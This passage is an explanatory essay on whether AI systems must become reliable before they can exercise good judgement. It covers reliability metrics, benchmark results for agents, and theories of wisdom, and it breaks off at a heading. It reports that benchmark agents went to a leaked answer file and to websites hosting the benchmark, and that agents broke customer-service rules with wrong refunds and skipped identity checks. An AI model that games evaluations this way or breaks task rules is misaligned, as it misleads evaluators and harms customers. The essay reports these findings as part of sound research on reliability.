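# Whether AI Systems Must Become Reliable Before They Can Exercise Good Judgement

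## What it means to say that reliability must come first

"Reliability must come first" is a view about the order in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems acquire their abilities, or should acquire them. The usual version is that a system must stop making basic mistakes before it can make difficult decisions well. People use the idea to predict what AI will be able to do, to decide how much authority to give it, and to choose what to research, and each of these uses needs a different argument.

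The question persists because current AI systems can do some very hard tasks but still fail some easy ones. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient calculation that had been open since 1979. In the same week, Google published 544 elementary questions in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* and asked the public for more that current models still get wrong. One sample question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

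The two events may involve different systems. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that Anthropic's proof came from an internal research model, and Google did not say which models miss the neon sign. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) calls the capabilities of leading systems "jagged" because the same systems excel on difficult tests and fail at some basic tasks.

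### The systems and how developers train them

A language model is a program that continues text. It produces the next word or piece of a word, adds it to the text and runs again. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) describes this loop. Developers train the model rather than writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model until its output fits a very large collection of examples. Many current models accept images as well as text.

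In a later stage of training, the model attempts a task and receives a score as a reward, and the procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Sometimes the score reflects human preferences. For mathematics and computer code, as Bengio and colleagues explain, it can come from verifying that the answer is correct. Such a check is possible when a model copies a blood value out of a patient's record, but much harder to imagine when it has to decide which patient should get a bed.

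An agent is an AI model that takes a series of actions with tools, such as a browser or a database, to finish a task. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Bengio and colleagues warn that benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system will be in practice. A hallucination is a false answer that a model produces when "I don't know" would have been the right response, usually in the same fluent style as a true answer.

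### Capability, reliability and judgement

A hospital might use an AI agent to help decide which patients get scarce intensive-care beds. One night, one bed is free and three patients need it. The bed would raise a 34-year-old's chance of survival from 70 to 90 per cent and a 71-year-old's from 20 to 45 per cent. The third patient needs it to recover from an operation that the hospital has already postponed twice and has promised for the morning. The agent must collect the facts from scanned notes, laboratory tables and bedside monitors, and it must get them right every night. It must then recommend one patient, although the hospital has no rule for ranking their claims. The 71-year-old would gain the most in chance of survival, the 34-year-old would probably gain the most in years of life, and the hospital has made the third patient a promise.

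Capability is what a system can do at least sometimes under good conditions. A system is capable of reading a handwritten note if, given a clean scan and a clear instruction, it sometimes succeeds by more than luck. Researchers do not all use the word this way. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026), capability depends on the probability that a model answers a given question correctly. Below a tiny bound ε, success is practically impossible; above a threshold δ, the model solves the question dependably; and between the two, its performance is hit-and-miss. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires average performance over many similar questions and phrasings to stay well above a baseline and survive small changes of wording. If "capable" includes consistency, then "a system must be reliable before it is capable" is true by definition and tells us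 nothing about AI. The first, weaker definition leaves the order of abilities open as a question of fact. It also means that one wrong answer cannot show that a capability is missing. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible explanations for a single failure, including a random slip in generation, an ambiguous question, or a fault in the software that extracts the answer.

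Reliability is how consistently, robustly and predictably a system does what it can do, and how bad its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took these four parts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than good average performance. A reliable bed agent reads the same chart the same way on every run, even when the laboratory software reorders its columns. It flags a smudged page that it has probably misread, and its errors are more likely to be wrong room numbers than wrong blood groups. Rabanser and colleagues regard all four parts as independent of raw capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable, and a modest one, such as the barcode reader on the hospital's medicine trolley, can be highly reliable within its limits.

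Judgement is deciding well where rules, calculation and available checks do not settle the answer. Johnson and colleagues list several reasons why calculation may not solve a problem, and at least two apply to the decision about the bed. The patients' claims appeal to values that share no common scale, and nobody can assign non-arbitrary probabilities to everything that might happen before morning, such as a road accident that fills the ward. Good judgement in such cases draws on metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. One of their examples is a world-class cardiologist who consults a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. The agent would do something similar if it asked a nurse which of two conflicting notes to trust. A reliable system also signals when it is likely to be wrong, so reliability and judgement overlap here, and much of the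 disagreement about which must come first arises from this overlap.

### Five claims about order

Someone who says that reliability must come first may mean any of the first four claims below. The last turns the order around.

- The dependence claim: good judgement cannot arise in a system that still fails at basic tasks.
- The accumulation claim: small errors multiply over many steps, so complex decisions fail until basic errors are very rare.
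- The permission claim: a system should show reliability before anyone gives it authority over weighty decisions.
- The priority claim: researchers should solve present reliability problems before they work on advanced judgement.
- The reverse claim: better judgement has to come first, because it is what removes many basic errors.

Dependence, accumulation and the reverse claim describe how AI systems work, so evidence about those systems can count against these three claims. Permission and priority are advice, and whether the advice is good also depends on its downsides and the alternatives. Any one of the five can be true while the other four are false.

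Both pieces of advice can be bad in the same hospital. Suppose no doctor is free at night, so without the agent the staff would draw lots to place patients, and they can move a wrongly placed patient within minutes. Patients would die while the hospital waited for the agent to build up a long track record, so the permission claim is false there. Suppose too that several companies are already removing the errors agents make in reading records. One more researcher would then achieve more by preparing cases and tests for judgement, so the priority claim is also false.

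Suppose that agents in that hospital can learn to compare patients only after they have learned to read records without slips. The dependence claim is then true, but the accumulation claim can still be false, because a bed decision may rest on only a few readings, with a nurse correcting each slip before it spreads. The reverse claim is also false, because an agent that still misreads records has no good judgement to help it stop misreading them.

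An agent might instead compare patients well whenever someone gives it correct information. Working alone, it must gather forty facts for each decision with nobody checking them, and one mistake spoils the recommendation. If it gets each fact right 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all forty right only about 67 per cent of the time (0.99^40). Its errors accumulate, but its ability to judge doesn't depend on its reliability. If the errors come from a poor scanner, better judgement won't fix them, so the reverse claim, that reliability depends on good judgement, is also false in this case.

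The agent may instead go wrong because it accepts whichever of two conflicting notes it reads first. Training it to judge which note to trust, and when to ask, then removes most of its errors. In this case only the reverse claim holds, because the agent gained judgement while it was still making basic errors, and it now catches its errors before they multiply.

Each of the two pieces of advice can hold just as easily without the other, and without the descriptive claims. Suppose all three descriptive claims are false: reading and weighing are unrelated skills, each decision is short, and only better scanners can cure misreading. A hospital with doctors on hand all night, where a wrongly refused bed can kill before anyone notices, should still demand a good record before it lets the agent decide, even if researchers elsewhere have no reason to put reliability first. Researchers might have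 excellent reason to put it first if misreadings harm patients today and a year's work would end them, while work on judgement is expected to yield nothing for a decade. That would be so even if every hospital's only alternative to the agent were drawing lots, which would leave it no reason to wait for a record.

### Necessary, helpful, evidential, or simply wiser to do first

The word "must" covers four relations here, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

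If reliable reading is necessary for judgement, no system can have the judgement without it, so a single genuine counterexample refutes the claim. The weaker claim that reliable reading is helpful means only that systems that have it will tend to judge better, so a few exceptions prove little. Researchers can distinguish the two claims by manipulating the supposed prerequisite. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, describes a method that measures performance on a target task three times: with nothing supplied, with correct results from the earlier steps, and with deliberately falsified ones. In this test, the bed agent would work from the raw records, then from a summary verified by a nurse, then from a summary with planted errors.

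If the system's recommendations become much better with the verified summary, then accurate reading helps. If, with the summary, it also weighs the three patients as well as an experienced doctor would, even though it regularly misreads charts on its own, then skill in reading is not necessary for skill in weighing. A good decision about a particular patient still needs correct facts about that patient, but a nurse can supply them. The need for correct facts therefore doesn't by itself show that the system must read without error before it can have judgement.

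Reliability can also be evidence of good judgement, which is a still looser relation. A hospital that catches a doctor misreading three charts in a week will reasonably start to worry about the doctor's judgement, since tiredness or carelessness would damage both. The hospital can draw this inference without believing that reading charts produces judgement, because in people the two tend to fail together. Developers produce AI systems very differently, and researchers have to find out whether the same failures go together in them.

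How a test's makers choose its questions also limits what we can conclude from a score. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model could answer (University of Sydney, 2026). That filter partly caused the low scores that followed. Google's request for everyday questions that models still get wrong selects for failure in a similar way. Such collections establish that the failures exist, but they are a poor guide to how common the failures are in ordinary work, and a worse one to whether a system that fails in these ways can weigh three patients' claims.

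Which task it is wiser to do first depends on cost, urgency and who else is already doing the work. A hospital may well replace its scanner before it convenes an ethics committee because the replacement takes a week, even though the committee could meet without the new scanner.

The five claims use these relations differently. Dependence is the claim that reliability is necessary for an ability, whereas accumulation is the claim that it is necessary for a result, which is that a long decision comes out right. The permission claim needs only evidence, because a good record gives the hospital grounds for trust whether or not it improves the agent's judgement. Priority is only a claim about which order is wise. The reverse claim, as worded, is that judgement is necessary for reliability, but a softer version, that better judgement merely helps to remove basic errors, is easier to defend.

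### Who tends to hold each claim

The dependence claim is usually more an intuition than a worked-out theory. It fits how schools teach arithmetic before algebra, and it is a natural reaction to seeing a chatbot fail an easy question and then reading its advice on a hard one. Engineers know that a chain of forty parts works only if all forty do, so the accumulation claim comes easily to them.

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan advocate the permission claim in *New Paper*, a summary of their reliability study for general readers. They suggest that organisations consider requiring agents to meet reliability thresholds before moving from testing into live use, much as aviation requires certification before service. The thresholds would be strictest for agents that work unattended and lower for tools whose output a person reviews, so a bed agent that only drafts suggestions for a doctor could go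 into use with a weaker record than one that assigns beds itself. They also lean towards the priority claim, since they want researchers to improve reliability as a goal separate from accuracy and expect poor reliability to hold back deployment otherwise, but they do not ask anyone to postpone work on judgement. Governments face the permission question too, and Bengio and colleagues describe the trade-off without settling it: keeping AI out of critical settings may forfeit benefits, while letting it in widely may raise the risk if the safeguards prove inadequate.

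Johnson and colleagues, a group of psychologists and computer scientists, come closest to the reverse claim, that AI needs good judgement before it can become reliable. They trace several failings of current AI, including unreliability, to a lack of wisdom, and above all to weak metacognition. They argue that a system that monitored its own strategies would notice when it was treating similar cases in wildly different ways and reject the strategies responsible. Yet they also want society to adopt such systems slowly, because no test given in advance can fully establish that a system is wise. They can therefore put judgement first in building AI and still want considerable caution before anyone lets it make decisions.

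## What reliability is and how well current systems do

Most benchmarks report only the share of tasks that an agent completed. Two agents with the same share can still be very different to work with. Suppose agent A solves the same 60 per cent of tasks every time and fails the other 40 per cent, while agent B has a 60 per cent chance of success on every task at every attempt. A benchmark that runs each task once would give both agents about 60 per cent. A hospital that used agent A to read records could find out which kinds it misreads and give those to a nurse. With agent B, somebody would have to check every record every time.

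We can tell the two apart by running each task several times. Researchers write pass@k for the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k for the chance that all k succeed. Averaged over the tasks, both figures are 60 per cent for agent A, whatever k is. For agent B, pass@5 is 99 per cent (1 − 0.4^5) and pass^5 is 7.8 per cent (0.6^5). If being capable of a task means succeeding at it at least sometimes, agent B is capable of all the tasks and agent A of only 60 per cent of them. Agent B is the better choice when an attempt can be checked quickly and with certainty, as a formal proof can, because its user can run it five times and keep an attempt that passes. Without such a check, the user can't pick out the good attempts, and pass^k matters more.

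Rabanser and colleagues turn this difference into a score called outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds on a task in a fraction p of its runs, the task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. The formula divides the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 1/4 and subtracts the result from one. A task scores 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if the runs split evenly, so agent A gets 1 and agent B gets 0.04. An agent that fails every task on every run also gets 1 by design, because Rabanser and colleagues want scores that do not simply repeat the accuracy figure.

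The formula gives scores that are too high when there are few runs. Five attempts by agent B will sometimes agree by luck, so its measured score would average about 0.23 instead of 0.04.

### The four parts and their formulas

The emphasis on consistency comes from fields where the same situation has to produce the same response. The US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and the US nuclear regulator sets mandatory response times for computers in reactors. Rabanser and colleagues compare an agent's outcomes, steps and resource use from run to run, and average the three scores to get an overall consistency score. For steps, they look separately at the mix of actions and their order. Resource use matters because a data-analysis agent that needs three tool calls on one run and 47 on an identical one is hard to budget for, even if both answers are right.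 Some work calls for variety, and a writing assistant that produced the same story every time would be useless, so they let users leave out measures that don't suit the job.

Robustness is stable performance when conditions change or get worse. Aviation engineers test it by running sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. For agents, the measure is accuracy under the changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80 per cent to 60 per cent when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75, and so does one that falls from 20 to 15. The researchers apply this ratio to three kinds of change: faults in the tools, a different format for the same data, and a different wording of the same request.

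Predictability is how well people can tell in advance when a system will fail. Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail, but for agents, the researchers rely on the agent's own stated confidence and measure its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate. To compute it, they sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, average the gaps weighted by bin size, and subtract the result from one. Discrimination is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. It is the fraction of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence, so random scores get about 0.5.

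An agent can have either property without the other. If a code reviewer is right 70 per cent of the time and states 70 per cent confidence about every piece of code, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which reviews to recheck. Another reviewer may state confidence far above its success rate but still rank its good reviews above its bad ones, so a team could accept the top half of its reviews and send the rest to a person. The summary measure for predictability, the Brier score, penalises both faults. It is one minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

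Safety here refers only to how often an agent breaks the rules of its task and how much harm the breaches could do. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours but tolerates minor faults far more often. The safety score is one minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. If safety were averaged in, an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1 per cent would look excellent.

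Rabanser and colleagues offer these formulas as a first step in measuring reliability, not as a new definition of it. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. The researchers think this definition cannot yet be applied directly to AI agents. It is unclear what counts as a failure, since an agent may reach the right result by a forbidden route, and nobody can list beforehand all the web pages and requests an agent will encounter.

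In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) stay closer to the traditional definition. They would require anyone who calls an AI system reliable to state what counts as failure, which conditions the claim covers and what evidence supports it, and to retest the affected parts after any change to the model, its instructions or its tools. They count a correct answer that rests on unsound reasoning as a failure, and they count a system as succeeding if it notices that its reasoning is incomplete and stops or asks a person. A benchmark based only on final answers would score both cases the opposite way. For example, a bed agent that passed an illegible page to a nurse would get no credit on a test that accepts only the right blood value. Their definition makes some metacognition part of reliability, so no system could be fully reliable without it.

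### The experiment

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that are conceptually simple for people but take several steps, such as searching the web, reading an attached spreadsheet and running a calculation. Each question has one short correct answer, and people typically get more than 90 per cent right. The other benchmark, τ-bench, simulates airline customer service. The agent talks to a simulated customer, follows the airline's rules and changes bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. The researchers used 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

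The researchers ran every task five times with the sampling temperature, a setting that adds randomness to a model's choice of words, at zero wherever the model allowed it. Results still vary at that setting, partly because the computers running the model round numbers slightly differently under different loads. The researchers then had a language model rewrite each instruction five times with the typos, abbreviations and fragments that real users produce. In other runs they made tool calls fail at random, renamed data fields and changed date formats. After each task they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A second language model checked the full record of each run for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

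They keep the results on a public website, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* (2026), which in late November 2026 still listed the same 15 agents. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May, so the results do not cover the stronger models released since then.

The website also documents two corrections to the preprint. Four readers independently noticed that the original formula for outcome consistency gave zero to every task on which the runs disagreed at all. The range of 30 to 75 per cent in Rabanser and colleagues' summary for general readers is therefore the share of tasks on which all runs agreed, and cannot be compared with later scores. The other correction concerns GAIA, where the agents could find the answers in a file in their working folder and many had gone straight to websites that host the benchmark. The team closed both routes before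 producing the final results.

### What the measurements show

The researchers' main finding is that two years of development greatly improved accuracy but only slightly improved reliability. Across all 15 agents, average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 per cent, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on the customer service benchmark but hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

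The website's pages *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* show how the parts of reliability changed on the customer-service tasks.

| Model and release | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Runs with no rule broken | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 20.5% | 0.76 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 36% | 0.70 |
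| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 60.3% | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 95% | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 79.5% | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 94% | 0.89 |

Accuracy nearly quadrupled from the first row to the last, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. Outcome consistency counts repeated failure as well as repeated success, so the small rise hides a change from consistently failing most tasks to consistently solving most of them. Although the protocol specifies five runs, the published percentages for these models fit three runs of each task (62 successes in 78 runs is 79.5 per cent). With three runs, a task scores 1 if they all agree and 1/9 if they do not, so one can calculate from the scores how many tasks had runs that all agreed. Claude 3 Haiku's runs agreed on 19 of the 26 tasks and GPT-5.5's on 21. Haiku failed at least 16 of its 19 every time, while GPT-5.5 solved at least 18 of its 21 every time.

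The share of tasks solved on all three runs therefore rose from at most 12 per cent to at least 69 per cent. This is a great improvement in reliability for an airline that wants each request handled correctly every time. Outcome consistency barely reflects the improvement because it scores repeated failure as highly as repeated success. "Small gains in reliability" is a fair summary of how orderly the agents' behaviour has become, but not of how often they now do the whole job repeatedly without a mistake.

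The overall score can mislead in the same way. The website's *Benchmark* page for GAIA lists an agent that gets 25.7 per cent of the questions right and has a reliability of 0.82. GPT-5.5, according to its own *Agent* page, gets 62.8 per cent right and has a reliability of 0.79. The weaker agent has the higher reliability score mainly because it tends to succeed and fail on the same questions each time (its outcome consistency is 0.82, against 0.60 for GPT-5.5). A user who needs correct answers would still choose GPT-5.5. In customer service, GPT-5.5 scores 0.83 for outcome consistency, so its consistency depends heavily on the kind of task.

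Calibration improved a good deal in recent models. Discrimination generally improved in customer service, but not noticeably on GAIA, and it got worse in some of the newest models. The most accurate agent on GAIA answered 79.2 per cent of the questions correctly, but its discrimination score is only 0.57, barely better than chance. Its Brier score is 0.80, worse than the score of about 0.84 it would have received by stating 79 per cent confidence in every answer. Its stated confidence is fairly close to its average accuracy but does little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so it would be of little use to a doctor deciding which answers to check.

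Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, although they tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues raised concerns about size before these agents existed, in their 2024 *Nature* paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. The newer results are more mixed than that title suggests. Models that reason at length before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't, though here too accuracy improved faster than reliability.

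The agents were much more consistent in their mix of actions than in the order they took them. On GAIA, as questions got harder, outcome consistency tended to rise steadily for some models and fall steadily for others. Rabanser and colleagues had thought that agents might be least consistent on medium questions, since they should nearly always pass easy ones and nearly always fail hard ones. The researchers found no clear relation between robustness and difficulty, and infer that robustness may depend more on how a model was built and trained than on the reasoning a particular task needs. If so, making a model better at hard problems will not necessarily make it less sensitive to wording.

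Agents were least robust to changes in wording. Most handled failing tools and reformatted data almost perfectly, but several lost accuracy when the same request was reworded, especially on GAIA. A slight misreading does little damage in customer service, where there are few valid sequences of actions, but on an open question it can start the agent on a completely different search.

The good scores for handling tool failures deserve less weight because the test was mild. It made 20 per cent of tool calls faulty, but the published procedure retries each faulty call up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 per cent, so only about one call in fifty would reach the agent as a failure (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021).

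Rule-breaking fell most clearly, from 64 per cent of customer-service runs for Claude 3 Haiku to 6 per cent for GPT-5.5. The average severity of a breach fell much less, from 0.7 to 0.6, which is still above medium, though GPT-5.5's average is based on about five runs. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation across the models.

### Whether a capable enough system is reliable anyway

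One objection is that reliability is not a separate goal from accuracy. A system that is always right is perfectly consistent, and it can truthfully state complete confidence in every answer. On this view, developers could concentrate on accuracy, and reliability would follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect system but reply that it has almost no practical force for an imperfect one. Current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and the researchers expect benchmark makers to keep producing harder tasks as models improve. As long as agents are imperfect, two with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. If an agent fails on a fixed and recognisable set of tasks, its developers can look for the cause and its users can avoid giving it those tasks. They can do neither if the agent fails on different tasks from run to run.

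The objection holds for consistency once average accuracy reaches around 99 per cent. For a given average accuracy a, outcome consistency is lowest when the agent has the same chance of success on every task, as agent B does, and this minimum is (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.04 at 60 per cent accuracy and 0.36 at 80 per cent, so equally accurate agents can still differ widely in consistency. At 99 per cent it is 0.96, so there may be little difference left to measure on narrow tasks that agents almost never get wrong.

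Accuracy is a much worse guide to how severe an agent's mistakes are. An agent that reads a thousand records at 99 per cent accuracy still makes about ten mistakes, and readers can't tell from the accuracy figure whether those mistakes are in room numbers or blood groups. A high score on one wording of a task also doesn't guarantee the same score on another. In their summary for general readers, Rabanser and colleagues say that for agents acting alone where the stakes are high, reliability would stop being a separate problem only once accuracy reached somewhere between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent. They do not think agents based on language models are on course to get there.

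They admit that they may be wrong. Reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly, and a straight line through the preprint's results would have reached perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt that projection because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the one before, so that going from 99 to 99.9 per cent takes about as much work as going from 90 to 99. Two years of data can't settle whether they are right.

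### How much weight the results can bear

Two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and one of them has only 26 tasks. On that benchmark, two tasks account for the whole difference in outcome consistency between a model from early 2024 and one from spring 2026. The direction of the larger changes, in accuracy, calibration and rule-breaking, is much safer to rely on than small differences between recent models.

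The researchers also ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and passes it the results. A different scaffold can change the score considerably. The Princeton results page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* gives that model 42.2 per cent on a scientific programming benchmark with one scaffold and 33.3 per cent with another. While checking their own scaffold for leaks, Rabanser and colleagues found that the agent had failed every GAIA task with one type of spreadsheet because some software was missing. To an outside observer, the model itself would have seemed unable to open a spreadsheet, even though it could do advanced research.

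GPT-4o judged which rules the agents had broken and how badly, and it can make mistakes. The temperature setting may also make the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice, because developers who want the highest accuracy may need to allow more randomness.

The study's choice of tasks matters most for the question of whether reliability must come before good judgement. Every GAIA question has one correct answer, and every customer-service task has one correct final state of the database. Agents became far more accurate at these tasks while their consistency hardly changed, which counts against the idea that capability in general has to wait for consistency. But the study includes no decision like the one about the intensive-care bed, where a choice can be bad even when all the facts are right.

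## What judgement is and how it is tested

Unlike a GAIA question, the decision about the intensive-care bed has no answer key. Johnson and colleagues start from problems of this kind when they define wisdom, by which they mean something very close to good judgement. They call a problem intractable if analysis alone cannot solve it, and list seven features that can make it so. A single problem may have several of them.

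| Feature | Why calculation fails | A hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Incommensurable values | The values share no common scale | Keeping a promise to one patient or adding years to another's life |
| Transformative outcome | The decision changes what the person wants | A patient decides whether to live on a ventilator, and may value that life differently once it begins |
| Radical uncertainty | Nobody can list every outcome or assign non-arbitrary probabilities | An unknown infection reaches the ward |
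| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start become large ones later | Staffing needs depend on the weather in a month's time |
| Non-stationarity | The underlying process keeps changing, so nobody can learn the odds | Last winter's survival rates come from an older strain of influenza |
| Out-of-distribution case | The case lies far beyond anyone's experience or data | A patient reacts badly to a drug that only a dozen people have ever taken |
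| Computational explosion | A best answer exists, but finding it would take an infeasible amount of computing | The ideal rota for every nurse and bed in a region over a year |

The last two features depend partly on who is deciding. An AI system trained on records from a thousand hospitals may recognise a reaction that no doctor on the ward has seen, and a fast enough computer may work out a rota that no human planner could. AI systems can therefore solve some problems by calculation that people can solve only by judgement. But no amount of data or computing will provide a common measure for a promise and a year of life. A test of judgement therefore needs conflicts between values as well as problems that are too big or too unfamiliar for a person.

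### Metacognition and the aim of a decision

According to Johnson and colleagues, people manage intractable problems with fairly simple strategies. A doctor may follow a rule of thumb such as "treat the sickest first", or imagine what could go wrong overnight and plan for it. But a strategy needs the right information, two sensible strategies can favour different patients, and either can fail when circumstances change. The doctor needs metacognition to notice what information is missing, choose between the strategies and reject a result that makes no sense. A machine with metacognition would model its own computations and use that model to improve later ones.

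Johnson and colleagues give six examples of metacognitive processes, and a good bed agent would need all of them:

- Intellectual humility is awareness of what one does not know. The agent recognises that a smudged page leaves a patient's kidney function in doubt.
- Epistemic deference is willingness to rely on someone better informed. The agent accepts the nurse's account over its own reading of the notes.
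- Scenario flexibility means considering several ways events could unfold, including one in which a second bed comes free at four in the morning.
- Context adaptability means spotting what makes a case like or unlike earlier ones, such as the two previous postponements of the same operation.
- Perspective seeking means asking the surgeon and the family for what each of them can add.
- Viewpoint balancing means recognising that their interests conflict and taking each into account.

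Calibration and discrimination measure part of intellectual humility and almost nothing else on this list. For example, an agent could state its confidence with perfect accuracy and still never think to ask the surgeon.

All six processes concern how someone reaches a decision. In Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argued that the aim matters just as much. He defined practical wisdom as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for a human life as a whole, and distinguished it from cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any end, good or bad. He would call a bed agent clever, but not wise, if it admitted its doubts, consulted everyone and imagined every scenario, all to find the patient whose insurer pays most. Johnson and colleagues point to evidence that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, and they suggest that wise AI might too.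 This evidence is a correlation among people, and nobody knows whether it will hold for systems that acquire their aims through training.

Aristotle also remarked that young people can become good at geometry and mathematics but not practically wise. He reasoned that mathematics is abstract, whereas practical wisdom requires familiarity with particular cases, which takes years of experience. On his view, a system's ability to prove theorems is little evidence of how it would allocate the bed. His explanation fits AI less well, because language models have been trained on descriptions of far more cases than any person encounters, although they have not had to live with the consequences of deciding them.

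Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, set a stricter standard in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He calls what computers do "reckoning", including the impressive pattern recognition of modern AI. He defines judgement as deliberation by someone who is committed to the world. Such a person cares whether a medical chart matches the patient, takes responsibility for the decision and gives up a belief when the facts contradict it. Someone who accepts this definition can accept all of an AI system's good test scores and still deny that it exercises judgement. If judgement is defined only as making good decisions, researchers can at least try to test for it without settling whether the system is committed in Smith's sense.

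### Expertise, rules and hard problems with checkable answers

Expertise is knowledge and skill in a field, and it is often enough to settle a question. A radiologist can tell a cyst from a tumour, and a biopsy will show whether she was right. If she sees a faint shadow on another scan and puts the chance of cancer at 2 per cent, that estimate is also expertise, because it can be checked against her record over many scans. She needs judgement to decide the borderline question of whether a 2 per cent chance justifies a biopsy and a week of fear for the patient. Once the hospital adopts a fixed threshold for calling patients back, she only has to apply it.

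*Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), a paper on AI in law and public administration, takes discretion to mean that people in authority decide each case individually because no rule fixes the answer. If a programmer turns the patterns in those decisions into a set of rules, the result no longer seems to fit this definition. Lawyers also distinguish rules, such as "drive below 50 kilometres an hour", from standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023), citing the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, notes that rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply because someone has to work out what they require in each situation.

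Many real cases fall between the two. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a federal appeals judge who asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The policy contains a rule about landscaping, but a judge has to decide whether the word covers installing a trampoline.

Difficulty is also separate from whether an answer can be checked. For almost everyone, proving VP ≠ VNP is vastly harder than the trampoline question, yet software can check a formal proof line by line. A mathematician's choice of which approach to spend the next year on is a borderline case. Nothing can check that choice when she makes it, although a finished proof would partly vindicate it. An AI system that can try a hundred approaches in a week and keep whichever passes the check needs much less of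 this kind of judgement than she does.

### Inconsistent experts and consistent mistakes

People with a reputation for good judgement are surprisingly inconsistent. *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) describes an audit at an insurance company whose underwriters set premiums for businesses. Executives wrote realistic cases, and several underwriters priced each one independently. For every pair of underwriters, the auditors divided the difference between the two premiums by the average of the two premiums. Executives expected a difference of about 10 per cent, but the median was 55 per cent, which is the difference between quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 for the same risk. The company's claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost, differed by 43 per cent.

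The audit compared different people, whereas tests of AI consistency usually compare repeated runs of one system. The nearest human equivalent is one person judging the same case twice. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein also report that when software developers estimated on two separate days how long the same tasks would take, their two estimates differed by 71 per cent on average.

*Noise* gives a formula that relates consistency to accuracy. The average squared error of a set of judgements equals bias² + noise², where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the judgements around their own average. Suppose the right premium for a factory is $10,000. A group of underwriters whose quotes average $10,000, with a noise of $2,000, has an average squared error of 4 million. A program that quotes $7,000 every time has no noise, but its bias of $3,000 gives it a squared error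 of 9 million, so it is less accurate than the underwriters despite being perfectly consistent.

The company could also ask four underwriters and average their quotes. If their errors are independent, that halves the noise to $1,000 and cuts the squared error to 1 million. Averaging four quotes from the program wouldn't reduce its error, because repeating the question doesn't change a consistent mistake. Noisy judgement can therefore contain a lot of skill that averaging reveals. But averaging doesn't help a customer who receives a single quote of $14,000. A hospital can't average across three patients either, although it could ask several doctors, or run an agent several times, and take a vote.

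### Scoring without an answer key

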